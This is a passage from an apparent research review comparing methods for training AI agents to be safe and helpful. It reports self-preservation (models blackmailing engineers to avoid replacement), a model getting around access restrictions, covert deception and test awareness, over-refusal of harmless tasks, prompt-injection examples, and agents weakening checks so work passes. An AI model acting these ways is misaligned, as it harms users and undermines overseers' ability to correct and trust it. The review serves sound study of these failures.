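Nothing in the original request called for a refusal, so a model could have refused every harmful message in its chat training and still have made this mistake. Plaut suggests that the developers' safety training may not carry over to complex agent tasks. But his experiment doesn't compare trajectories with single replies as training data, so it can't show that only trajectories would have fixed the problem.

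### How much safety survived helpfulness training

After safety training, Plaut trained the same models for helpfulness to see whether they would return to their old habits. His persistence metric compares three versions of a model, one trained only for safety ($S$), one trained only for helpfulness ($H$), and one trained for safety and then for helpfulness ($S,H$):

$$\text{Persist}(S)=\frac{\text{Safety}(S,H)-\text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S)-\text{Safety}(H)}.$$

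A persistence of 1 means the helpfulness training did not reduce safety, and 0 means the model ended up no safer than if it had never had the safety training. Phi 4, for example, averaged 2.66 for safety after safety training alone, 1.55 after helpfulness training alone, and 2.39 after both in sequence, so its persistence is $(2.39-1.55)/(2.66-1.55)=0.76$.

On average, 84 percent of the safety gains survived at each of two settings for how far training could move a model from its starting point. In these main runs, Plaut trained a small set of added parameters and left the original network fixed. When he repeated the experiment with a larger set, 80 percent survived at one setting and 92 percent at the other. When safety training came second, only 11 and 4 percent of the helpfulness gains survived at the two settings in the main runs.

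The table averages Plaut's published scores over the four models and both evaluators, for the setting that allowed larger changes.

| Training | Safety (0–3) | Helpfulness (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

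These averages make the persistence result look less impressive. Helpfulness training on its own didn't raise helpfulness. The models started at 2.22, so they may have had little room to improve, but that can't be the explanation after safety training, which had lowered helpfulness to 1.48. Training on thousands of pairs favoring more helpful trajectories then restored only 0.14 of the 0.74 points lost. Safety learned from trajectories may be hard to undo, or this helpfulness training may have been weak. Plaut is skeptical of the second explanation but hasn't ruled it out.

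### Caution or judgment

Plaut also plotted each trained model's change in safety from the original model against its change in helpfulness. The points fell close to a downward-sloping line ($R^2=0.77$). The order of training, the choice of goal and the strength of training changed where a model landed on the line, but no setting clearly moved a model off it towards being both safer and more helpful.

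One would expect that pattern if training had mostly changed the models' general willingness to act, because a more cautious agent avoids more accidents but finishes fewer jobs. An agent with better judgment would check only when it mattered, so it could become safer without losing much helpfulness.

The training data contained examples of good judgment. An agent that uses its tools to find out what is safe and then completes the task typically scores 3 for both safety and helpfulness. One that identifies the missing details and offers the user clear options scores 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. Some of the OpenAI models in the collection were good at this, including GPT-5.1, which scored 2.51 for safety and 2.60 for helpfulness with one evaluator, and 2.19 and 2.48 with the other. Safety and helpfulness were almost unrelated across the trajectories ($R^2=0.01$), so the models trained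 on them can't simply have copied the trade-off.

However, the way Plaut built the combined pairs may explain part of the failure. The two trajectories in a pair had to differ by at least two points in their average scores. A careful, complete trajectory scores 3 for both safety and helpfulness, for an average of 3. A flat refusal typically scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, for an average of 1.5. A reckless success scores 0 or 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, for an average of 1.5 or 2. The careful trajectory beats both by less than two points, so neither comparison could enter the combined set. Most of the remaining comparisons were with trajectories that did badly on both measures, so a model trained on them would seldom learn that careful work is better than refusing or rushing.

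The combined sets were also small, with about 2,100 and 3,600 pairs, compared with 10,000 to 13,000 in the single-goal sets. Plaut partly made up for this by training on them three times. He leaves open whether the trade-off comes from the training method, a shortage of data or a deeper conflict between safety and helpfulness.

Where the training example ends also matters. In the metformin task, the trajectory ended with the agent's question to the user. Nobody supplied the dose, so the agent could not finish the job, and the evaluator could not give it full credit for asking. If the example had included the user's answer and the agent's next steps, the careful agent might have scored 3 on both measures. The early ending can't explain the whole trade-off, because the safety-trained models averaged 1.48 for helpfulness, well below the 2 that a good question usually earns.

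### MOSAIC

Later methods try to teach the difference between caution and judgment more directly. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a paper on agents that operate computers, describes a broader move away from training on refusals alone. AgentAlign, for example, trains on both refusals of harmful requests and records of multi-step tool use on harmless ones. RUBAS gives each trajectory separate scores for helpfulness and for the safety of its tool use, tool inputs and responses.

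*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) goes further and changes what the agent does at each step. Its method, MOSAIC, has the agent write a plan, optionally write a safety check, and then call a tool, give a final answer or refuse. The check covers matters such as possible harm, changes to permissions and whether the agent could undo the action. Refusing is itself a tool call, which ends the task and records a reason. The agent can therefore refuse at step 12 as easily as at step 1, and training can reward or penalize that choice like any other action.

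For each training task, the agent makes four attempts. A judge model, GPT-4o, compares the complete trajectories in each of the six pairs and picks the safer and more appropriate one, or declares a tie. A trajectory earns 1 point for a win and half a point for a tie, so its total ranges from 0 to 3. Smaller reward terms encourage correct formatting and penalize long turns. As in SaFeR-Steer, training then favors the attempts with above-average rewards.

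If the judge only marked each trajectory as appropriate or inappropriate, four acceptable attempts would get the same score and the model would learn nothing from them, as with equal scores in TAD-Align. A pairwise comparison can still rank an attempt in which the model checked the facts above one in which it guessed.

One published example shows how this reward can also teach over-refusal. A user makes a harmless request for a summary of recent research on sound therapy. In one attempt, the agent finds a research file and summarizes it. In two others, it answers from general knowledge, and in the fourth it refuses. The file-based answer gets 2.5 points, the refusal gets 2, and the general answers get 1 and 0.5. The refusal scores above the average of 1.5, so this part of the reward makes refusal more likely, even though the agent should not refuse harmless tasks under the judge's instructions.

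Agarwal and colleagues trained four open-weight models on one collection of agent tasks and tested them on other collections. The table shows the percentages before and after training. The refusal figures come from AgentHarm, which pairs harmful tasks with similar harmless ones. The remaining columns come from Agent Security Bench, where an attacker adds an instruction to the user's prompt to divert the agent from its task.

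| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Injected instructions followed | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 → 87 | 13 → 15 | 55 → 42 | 90 → 84 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86 → 89 | 13 → 23 | 46 → 29 | 44 → 85 |
| Phi-4 | 94 → 88 | 43 → 19 | 19 → 28 | 78 → 91 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 98 → 98 | 34 → 39 | 31 → 26 | 84 → 79 |

The trade-off between safety and usefulness is still visible. After training, the three Qwen models followed fewer injected instructions but refused more harmless tasks. Phi-4 began as a very cautious model that refused 43 percent of harmless tasks. Training made it refuse fewer of them but follow more injected instructions. Agarwal and colleagues had written in an earlier abstract that MOSAIC preserves or improves performance on harmless tasks, but the 2026 conference version reports the drawbacks in full.

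In some results, safety and usefulness seem to improve together. Qwen3-4B almost doubled the share of harmless tasks it completed and became harder to hijack, although its turns also became much shorter, and the gains may reflect efficiency more than judgment. Qwen2.5-7B's harm score on AgentHarm fell from 0.18 to 0.09, while it refused only slightly more harmless tasks. The quality of its work on the harmless tasks it accepted rose from 0.51 to 0.61.

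A test of privacy in ordinary tool use is closer to the legitimate requests in Plaut's study, and it covered two of the models he trained. After MOSAIC training, Qwen2.5-7B leaked private information in 26 percent of trajectories, down from 32 percent, and its helpfulness rose from 1.79 to 1.90 out of 3. Phi-4's leaks fell from 38 to 32 percent, but its helpfulness also fell, from 2.61 to 2.27. The leakage rate among Phi-4's helpful responses hardly changed, so it leaked less mostly because it helped less.

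Even the Qwen2.5-7B result depends on the run. The researchers repeated its training six times with identical settings. The model refused 94 percent of harmful tasks and 31 percent of harmless ones after one run, and 75 and 8 percent after another. The best combination of the two rates was 88 and 11 percent. Chance alone can evidently change refusal rates a great deal, and the other three models had only one run each.

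The explicit safety check also seems to make models more cautious. When Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B without it, refusals of harmful tasks fell from 87 to 59 percent, and refusals of harmless tasks from 15 to 7 percent. A check and a refusal tool can also change behavior without training. GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused a harmful AgentHarm task when they had neither. With both, they refused more than 90 percent of the harmful tasks, but also 19 and 24 percent of the harmless ones, respectively.

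### Learning from failed trajectories

Most of Plaut's pairs came from models other than the one he was training, so they were not on-policy data. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) proposes FATE, a method that starts from the model's own failures. The agent attempts a set of tasks, and automatic checks pick out the trajectories that went wrong. The same model then receives the task, its failed trajectory and the feedback, and writes eight corrected versions.

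Many of these repairs are poor, so the checks score each one for security, usefulness, avoidance of needless refusal, and valid use of tools. A repair must reach a minimum score on the last three to become training data, which rules out refusing everything as a solution. Among the repairs that pass, the method discards any repair if another scores at least as well on all four measures and better on at least one. The model first learns to reproduce the selected repairs and then practices writing new ones, with a reward based on the same four scores. The cycle runs twice.

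In one example, a user asks the agent to find a flight's arrival time in a message and add it to a travel note. The message ends with a planted instruction to forward the note to an outside address. The original agent prepares to forward the note and never updates it. In the selected repair, the agent ignores the planted instruction and adds the arrival time to the note. A trajectory in which the agent refused the whole task would have been secure but not useful enough to meet the minimum.

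After FATE, Qwen3-8B followed the attacker 54.0 percent of the time on held-out tasks with planted instructions, down from 81.2 percent. It completed the user's own task 39.2 percent of the time, up from 13.2 percent. Compliance with openly harmful requests fell from 71.9 to 12.5 percent. Needless refusals fell from 10.4 to 8.2 percent, and success on harmless tasks rose from 74.2 to 83.6 percent. Four other models from different developers showed similar gains on the tests of attacks, harmful requests and needless refusals.

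This is the strongest evidence among these methods that training on trajectories can improve safety and usefulness together. But improving both was easier with these attacks than in Plaut's tasks, because an agent that follows a planted instruction is both unsafe and distracted from its job. Learning to ignore such instructions should therefore improve both scores. In the metformin request, however, the user does want the agent to act, and the safe course is to delay. Yin and colleagues did not test their method on ambiguous requests like this.

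The trade-off between security and usefulness also reappears in the researchers' own variations of the method. Putting more weight on security reduced successful attacks to 52.6 percent but lowered task success under attack to 33.4 percent. Putting more weight on usefulness raised task success to 43.8 percent and successful attacks to 57.8 percent. When the researchers selected repairs for security alone, attacks succeeded 55.2 percent of the time, about as often as with the full method, but task success was only 28.6 percent. Every version of the full method improved on the original model, so the extra objectives seem to reduce the trade-off but not eliminate it.

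FATE's advantage over other defenses is smaller than the paper's summary suggests. Yin and colleagues report a 33.5 percent reduction in attack success compared with strong baselines, but that figure matches the comparison with the untrained model. An existing filter that restricts the agent's tools reduced attack success to 55.2 percent without any training, about one percentage point worse than FATE, so more than half of the attacks still worked against either defense. FATE did better on task success, at 39.2 percent compared with the filter's 31.2 percent.

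### Adding constraints while the agent works

If a model already knows how to be careful, a developer might get it to act on that knowledge without changing its parameters. *LCO* (Wan, Chen et al., 2026) takes this approach. Before a task, the agent writes three to five specific safety rules for itself, such as not deleting protected files. It then generates several candidate actions. The method combines the best candidates, alters the worst, and has GPT-4o choose one that balances safety and effectiveness. If every candidate breaks the rules, the agent stops.

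Wan and colleagues also used ToolEmu, and found that the share of GPT-4's tasks with unsafe behavior fell from 22.2 to 7.0 percent, while helpfulness slipped from 7.57 to 7.28. With Qwen2.5-72B, unsafe behavior fell from 21.5 to 4.2 percent and helpfulness rose from 6.69 to 7.06. These results look much better than Plaut's trade-off and suggest that at least some models can find safer ways to do a job when something prompts them to look. But these models are far larger than Plaut's, and the two studies score helpfulness differently. Plaut removed every reference to safety from ToolEmu's helpfulness instructions because the original version largely measured whether the agent had completed the task safely.

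Wan and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal directly. Stopping when all candidates look unsafe could block legitimate work, and an average helpfulness score might hide that. They also report inconsistent unsafe rates for GPT-4 with LCO, 6.99 percent in the main comparison and 0.69 percent in a test of the method's separate parts. On GPT-3.5, simply telling the model to put safety first gave the same unsafe rate as LCO, 6.99 percent, with higher helpfulness (8.41 against 6.24).

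The extra search takes time and computing power on every task. In one comparison, generating three candidates at a time raised the number of model calls per task from 4.6 to 24.4. Training could in principle make the model equally careful without repeating this search for every task, which is one reason to keep working on training despite the mixed results so far.

### A model that works for hours or days

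The tasks in these experiments are short. MOSAIC, for instance, limited its training trajectories to 20 turns. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for much longer. OpenAI tested the model before letting staff use it, but the tests missed failures that appeared only in long-running work. In several cases, the model got around access restrictions to keep pursuing a task. OpenAI paused access to the model and later restored it on a limited basis.

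The company concludes that each step can look acceptable on its own even when the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. It built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that checks the whole trajectory as it develops and can pause the work. This supports the view that judging actions one at a time can miss what an agent is doing, although catching bad behavior with a monitor doesn't necessarily teach the model to avoid it.

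OpenAI also trained its model to remember instructions over long rollouts, meaning long runs of a task, after finding that its models became worse at this as rollouts went on. The resulting model "remained aligned through longer rollouts". Some unsafe behavior in long tasks may therefore come from losing track of a rule, as the office agent could have done if a summary had dropped the manager's instruction about emails.

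OpenAI gives no figures for this training. It doesn't say how long the model stayed aligned before and after the training, or whether over-refusal changed. It also doesn't say whether OpenAI scored whole trajectories or single actions with their histories.

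## The case that content and variety matter more than length

Anthropic made its models behave much better as agents by using training data that contained no agent tasks. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods, which the company developed after problems surfaced in its Claude 4 models. The paper's experiments are the main evidence for the view that how safe behavior generalizes depends much more on what the examples teach and how varied they are than on how long they are.

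The agentic misalignment evaluation gives a model a goal and control of a fictional company's email. It then lets the model discover that the company is about to replace it and that it could prevent this by doing something harmful, such as blackmailing an engineer. Kutasov and colleagues usually average results from the blackmail scenario with those from two others, in which the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

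### A gap in Claude 4's safety training

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for Claude 4's failures. Training might have rewarded bad behavior by accident, training for general abilities might have had a bad side effect, or the safety training might have left a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's alignment data was ordinary chats without tools, which had been enough while people used the models mainly for chat.

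The researchers think the model reverted to behavior learned in pretraining in agent tasks. Its pretraining data included many science fiction stories in which an AI behaves badly, and a prompt about an AI facing replacement resembles the opening of such a story. In a test involving sabotage of cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The safety training had apparently become tied in part to a character named Claude. The researchers also found that alignment improved during further reinforcement learning, even in a model trained on none of their new data, so the rewards were probably not causing the problem.

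Anthropic started with something close to training on examples of agents behaving well, and it worked poorly, even though people who favor training on trajectories could conclude from this diagnosis that Claude 4 needed such examples.

### The same decision with better reasons

The researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios resembling the evaluation, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the resulting transcripts, all of which a judge model had checked to confirm that the assistant never took the unethical option. Misalignment fell only from 22 to 15 percent. Selecting transcripts with the preference model from Anthropic's regular training worked even less well, probably because that model judged such situations poorly.

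The researchers then added an instruction when generating the responses. In the best version, they told the assistant to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to oppose deception, and to argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. They removed the instruction before training, so the model trained only on the scenario and the improved response. Misalignment fell to about 3 percent.

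The assistant made the right choice in both sets of transcripts, but in the second it spent more effort explaining why. In one of the original responses, it discussed its goals at length and ruled out sabotage in a sentence. In a response written with the added instruction, it worked through its duties not to deceive anyone or falsify records, and then looked for a legitimate way to raise its concerns. (These explanations were part of the visible response, since the researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning.)

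This is the cleanest comparison in the study, because the scenarios were of the same kind and the results were similar when every dataset contained 8,000 transcripts. The difference between 15 and 3 percent must therefore come mostly from what the responses contained.

### Advice to people facing a dilemma

Training on scenarios this close to the test could still teach a narrow lesson, so Kutasov and colleagues also built a dataset called "difficult advice", in which the user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defenses cut off more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to pick a threshold, explains that the decision belongs to people who know the grid, and suggests ways to make human approval faster. The example is one user message and one reply, with no tools.

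Three million tokens of this advice reduced misalignment as much as 85 million tokens of the improved test-like data. The table gives the rates for Claude Sonnet 4.

| Training data | Misalignment (%) |
|---|---|
| None added | 22 |
| Test-like scenarios, filtered for good choices (30 million tokens) | 15 |
| Test-like scenarios with reasoning about values (29 million tokens) | about 3 |
| Test-like scenarios with reasoning about values (85 million tokens) | about 1 |
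| Advice on users' dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1 |
| Advice, without the step that rewrites the prompts | 2 |
| Advice, without the step that rewrites the responses | 19 |

The last row shows how much the writing mattered. To make the dataset, Claude drafted a user's question around one principle from its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. Claude then improved the question, answered it, and rewrote the answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Skipping that rewrite left the model almost as misaligned as before. Training on chat about ethical dilemmas evidently helps little unless the answers are excellent.

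The published reasoning from the blackmail scenario also changed. Before the training, a model wrote that being shut down would stop it from serving its goal, and that using an engineer's affair as leverage was the most effective way to prevent the shutdown. After training on the advice, a model listed five options and chose to comply, reasoning that the company's leaders had the right to replace it.

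The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many kinds of misconduct. Models trained on either amount of test-like data scored lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic trained on test-like scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the evaluation. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on those scenarios. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

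### Documents with no turns at all

If the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, a developer could try changing the pretraining data. Synthetic document training does this by continuing pretraining on texts that another model has written. Kutasov and colleagues used imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about Claude's constitution, and fiction about AI systems that behave well. They then fine-tuned the model on a small, general set of chats so it could hold a conversation.

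The best mixture of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The starting rate is higher than 22 percent because it covers only the blackmail scenario and comes from a model at an earlier stage of training. None of the stories was written to address blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations with users. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. Stories may help because they can narrate why a character makes a decision, but the researchers aren't sure why they work.

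Training on documents required far more text than training on advice. One collection of more than 300 million tokens reduced the blackmail rate from over 60 percent to 25 percent, and the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens.

Kutasov and colleagues also rewrote their documents as chats, in which a user asks a question and the assistant answers with a lightly rephrased version of the text. Models trained on the original documents remembered the constitution better and made up fewer details about it, but the gap between the two formats was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, whereas chat mostly teaches them how to use their knowledge. Format therefore mattered when the content was nearly the same, but this comparison measured knowledge and stated values, not behavior in agent tasks.

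A further experiment tested whether the benefits would survive later training. The researchers took four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had been trained on the constitution documents, and gave them all reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Those three kept their advantage throughout.

### Tools that the model never needs

The last experiment in *Teaching Claude Why* concerns variety. Anthropic's harmlessness environments for reinforcement learning mostly consisted of a harmful request or a jailbreak attempt, with a short system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or none. The researchers added tool definitions to some of these environments and made the system prompts longer and more varied. They didn't change the user's request, and the tools didn't help answer it.

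Models trained on a mixture that included the altered environments improved faster on the agentic tests. Kutasov and colleagues call the effect "small but significant" in their results, but in their introduction they describe the reduction in misalignment as substantial. They changed the tool definitions and the system prompts together, so the experiment can't show which change helped.

### How far this counts against matching the unit

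Training on advice in single replies and training on documents both helped a great deal in stopping an agent from blackmailing people, so safe habits can spread beyond interactions built like the training examples. One plausible reason is that Sonnet 4 could already read email and use tools before the researchers trained it on the advice. The advice only had to change what the model was willing to do with those abilities, and a principle such as respecting legitimate decisions applies equally to a user's problem and to the model's own.

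Single replies are also easy to improve. Claude could check an advice reply against the constitution and fix whatever was wrong, and this step accounted for most of the benefit. Rewriting a long trajectory is harder because changing one action can make the later tool results impossible.

However, Kutasov and colleagues never varied the unit while keeping the content fixed. A direct test would express the same principles in advice, in single agent decisions and in complete trajectories, with equal care and equal amounts of text. In their experiments, the advice went through a final rewrite that the test-like responses did not. When both were written under an added instruction and neither was rewritten, the advice left misalignment at 19 percent, while the test-like responses brought it down to about 3 percent, though they contained about ten times as many tokens. The advantage of the advice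 may therefore have come from better writing, in which case it would not be evidence against using training data that resemble the test.

The result with unused tools also suggests that the model responds partly to what a situation looks like, since merely listing tools helped safety training carry over to agents. If so, the model might behave well only where the context resembles its safety training. Examples in which an agent uses its tools might help even more, but the experiment did not include any.

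The tests were also few, and they involved flagrant wrongs, such as blackmailing or framing someone, which a model with sound values has good reason to avoid whatever its instructions. The office agent's polite email, by contrast, was wrong only because it broke a rule given 39 steps earlier. Better values may not help a model that has lost track of such a rule, and none of these experiments tested whether they do.

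All the models came from one lab, which also wrote the constitution and most of the tests. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the agentic misalignment evaluation, but in July 2026 Anthropic published four case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers. New situations evidently still bring out behavior that the earlier tests did not.

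### Deliberative alignment

More than a year earlier, OpenAI had tried to teach models the reasons behind safe behavior. Under ordinary safety training, a model has to work out the rules from many labeled examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) presents a method that teaches the model the text of the rules and trains it to reason about them before answering.

The method starts with a reasoning model trained for helpfulness but not on any safety data. OpenAI puts the relevant safety rules in the system prompt, has a model reason about a request and answer it, then removes the rules from the prompt. Fine-tuning on the remaining reasoning and answers teaches the model to recall the rules without having them in the prompt. OpenAI then applies reinforcement learning with a reward model that has access to the rules. Anthropic also added guidance to generate the responses in its advice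 dataset, then deleted the guidance before training.

In OpenAI's main example, a user asks in a simple cipher how to take untraceable payments for a website so that the police can't find him. The model decodes the message, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses. OpenAI reported that its o1 model, trained this way, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless requests, and that the training carried over well to unfamiliar safety problems.

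OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) later applied the method to agents. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about a short set of principles against covert actions, which they define as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. Different researchers independently built more than 180 test environments so that the tests would not resemble the training. Covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

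This is strong evidence from outside Anthropic that written principles can carry over to new agent tasks. But the training also made the models more aware that they were being tested, which by itself reduced covert actions. When the researchers removed this awareness from a model's reasoning, covert actions became more common. Deception in conversations representative of real ChatGPT use fell much less, from 31.4 to 14.2 percent. OpenAI does not fully understand why, and it measured this deception differently, so the two reductions are not directly comparable.

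Models trained this way can still revert to earlier behavior, much as Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 did. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used open reasoning models to write the examples and fine-tuned six smaller models on them. When a trained model gave an unsafe answer, its internal activity tended to be closer to that of the model before safety training. For many requests that got an unsafe answer on one attempt, the models answered safely on more than half of eight attempts.

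The researchers used this pattern to pick, from the eight answers, the one whose internal activity differed most from the original model's. Averaged over the combinations of models they tried, this reduced successful attacks by 28 to 35 percent on three benchmarks. It also lowered scores by 7.6 percent on a mathematics test and 11.4 percent on a knowledge test, a drop that Pathmanathan and Huang describe as minimal. Their results suggest that learning to reason about rules masks the model's earlier tendencies without removing them.

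### Model Spec Midtraining

Documents and example conversations may serve different purposes in training. The same examples often fit several principles, and documents can indicate which one the developer has in mind. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues tested this idea with researchers at Anthropic, using open models from other companies. A model spec, such as Claude's constitution, describes how a model should behave. In midtraining, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained the models on synthetic documents that discussed the spec.

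In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues trained two copies of a Llama model on the same chats, in which the assistant expressed cheese preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. After the chat training, the first copy preferred affordable items in subjects such as art and transportation, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Since the chats were identical in length and wording, the difference came entirely from the documents.

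For the agentic misalignment evaluation, Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust arguments that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. After midtraining, they fine-tuned the models on single-turn conversations, but the evaluation involves long contexts, tool use, and a threat that the model must discover on its own.

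In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues reran the evaluation on the models that Li and colleagues had released. The table gives both sets of misalignment rates in percent. The middle row is a baseline modeled on the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, Li | Qwen2.5-32B, Baines | Qwen3-32B, Li | Qwen3-32B, Baines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
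| None added | 68 | 67 | 54 | 51 |
| Single-turn conversations with reasoning | 48 | 48 | 14 | 14 |
| Spec documents, then the same conversations | 5 | 3 | 7 | 11 |

The documents helped Qwen2.5 enormously and Qwen3 only a little, especially in the repeat measurements. Most of Qwen3's improvement came from the single-turn conversations. When Li and colleagues increased the number of these conversations from 1,250 to 80,000, Qwen3's misalignment approached zero without any documents. Single-turn data can therefore be enough to pass this test, and the documents mainly helped Qwen3 by reducing the number of conversations it needed by a factor of about ten.

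Li and colleagues also compared three versions of the spec, all with the same five rules. One stated the rules alone, another explained the values behind them, and a third, as long as the second, divided them into more detailed rules. Explanations and extra detail both reduced misalignment, but explanations were better at preventing the model from reinterpreting its safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of such reinterpretation was 20 percent with the rules alone, 12 percent with the detailed rules, and 2 percent with the explanations.

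### Tests of the same idea elsewhere

Researchers at Google DeepMind adapted both Anthropic methods to Gemini 3 Flash in 2026. They wrote single-turn advice that displayed a set of desirable traits, then tested the model in situations unlike that data. In one test, the model acted as a therapist over many turns while a simulated client tried to get it to endorse delusions. In another, an auditing model pressed it over five turns to abandon a trait. Two other tests involved tools, and one of these was agentic misalignment.

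The advice improved results on all four tests, though only mildly on some. This supports Anthropic's finding with a different company's model and extends it from agent tasks to multi-turn conversations. However, the researchers used the auditing test to refine their method, so that test was not an independent check. They also did not compare their results with those from multi-turn training data.

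Midtraining on documents helped on most of the tests, but it took many weeks to get right, and early attempts badly damaged the model's abilities. In an early dataset, the assistant asked for clarification whenever a question was vague. Each example was sensible, but the trained model began asking for clarification about everything, including "What is 1+1?" The researchers then built a tool to find patterns that recur too often across a dataset. Variety here means showing the model when a good habit does not apply, as well as when it does.

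OpenAI has had mixed results with broad training of this kind. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) compares three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. One read about 340 million tokens of documents about AI systems that choose well, another read a similar amount about AI systems that choose badly, and the third read neither. All three were then trained in mathematics, coding and other reasoning. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the first model did best and the second did worst, as expected. On agentic tests, their average scores did not differ significantly, and the model that had read about bad behavior did best on some individual tests.

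This does not directly contradict Anthropic's results. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, whereas Kutasov and colleagues followed theirs with reinforcement learning for harmlessness, and Li and colleagues fine-tuned on conversations that applied the spec. The documents also differed, since OpenAI's described what AI systems did in fictional scenarios and did not teach a spec. Documents may work mainly by changing what a model learns from later safety examples, in which case they would do little without those examples. In June 2026, OpenAI reported broad gains in alignment from adding a small share of data on beneficial traits to otherwise standard reinforcement learning.

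Baines and colleagues looked for the conditions under which documents stop working. They began with the cheese experiment, which they repeated as closely as they could on six models. Documents can make a model more pro-American without changing what it learns from the chats, so the researchers calculated

$$I=T_{DC}-T_{C}-T_{D}+T_{0},$$

where $T$ is how strongly a model expresses the value after documents and chats ($DC$), chats alone ($C$), documents alone ($D$), or neither ($0$). If documents alone add 10 points, chats alone add 10, and both together add 20, then $I$ is zero and the documents have not changed the lesson of the chats. Of the twelve combinations of model and value, $I$ was clearly positive in six, marginally so in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five. The effect that Li and colleagues found is real in some models but far from dependable.

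The main experiment by Baines and colleagues used an invented world in which a model assigns crews to trading ships. The model could follow a charter, which gives priority to qualified crews that have had the least work, or it could pick the cheapest crew. The researchers first trained a model on documents describing dispatchers who follow the charter, for a total of 190 million tokens including repeated passes. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 single-turn examples in which both principles led to the same choice. When the principles later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

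The researchers then replaced 164 of those examples, or 2 percent, with cases where the dispatcher violated the charter by picking the cheapest crew. After that, the model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. In conversation, it could still describe the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so asking the model about its principles would not have revealed the change in its behavior.

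All the fine-tuning examples had one message and one reply, so the unit stayed fixed while a small change in content reversed the model's behavior. This supports the view that content matters a great deal, but it also gives developers less reason to hope that well-chosen principles will make up for flaws elsewhere in the training data. The spec about self-preservation held up better. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2 percent of Qwen2.5's good examples with bad ones, misalignment rose from 6 to 31 percent in the model trained on the documents, compared with 65 percent in the model that was not. With 20 percent bad examples, the documents no longer kept the model below its original rate.

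Training on documents also worked poorly for rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. When the examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses, the largest model followed those five almost perfectly but followed the other two only 53 percent of the time, up from 19 percent without the charter documents. A smaller model improved from 26 to 37 percent on those two. Both gains shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions.

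*Teaching Claude Why* had shown a complementary result, that test-like examples of good choices taught Claude little without the reasons behind them. The evidence fits Kutasov and colleagues' own recommendation to combine principles with demonstrations better than it fits the idea that principles alone are enough.

Safe conduct may also be harder to generalize than competence, whatever the training data. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares models trained to imitate a safe teacher with models trained to imitate one that ignored safety. Both learned their training tasks about equally easily, but the models with the safe teacher had much more trouble on new tasks. The paper's explanation is that what counts as safe depends on the task in complicated ways. For instance, the steps for sending an email are the same in any office, but the rules about whether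 an agent may send it differ. If this is right, more demonstrations from the same set of tasks may not be enough to make safety generalize, even if each one is a complete and careful trajectory.

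## The case for keeping the rewarded horizon short

Training on reward summed over a long episode reinforces early steps that raise later scores, even steps no overseer would have approved. SaFeR-Steer's dialogue-level reward and Lang and colleagues' preferences between complete conversations are both designed to pass credit back to earlier turns, since a good question at turn 2 may lead to a good answer at turn 5. But an agent might also weaken a check at step 3 so that its work passes at step 30. The reward at step 30 would then make the agent more likely to weaken the check next time.

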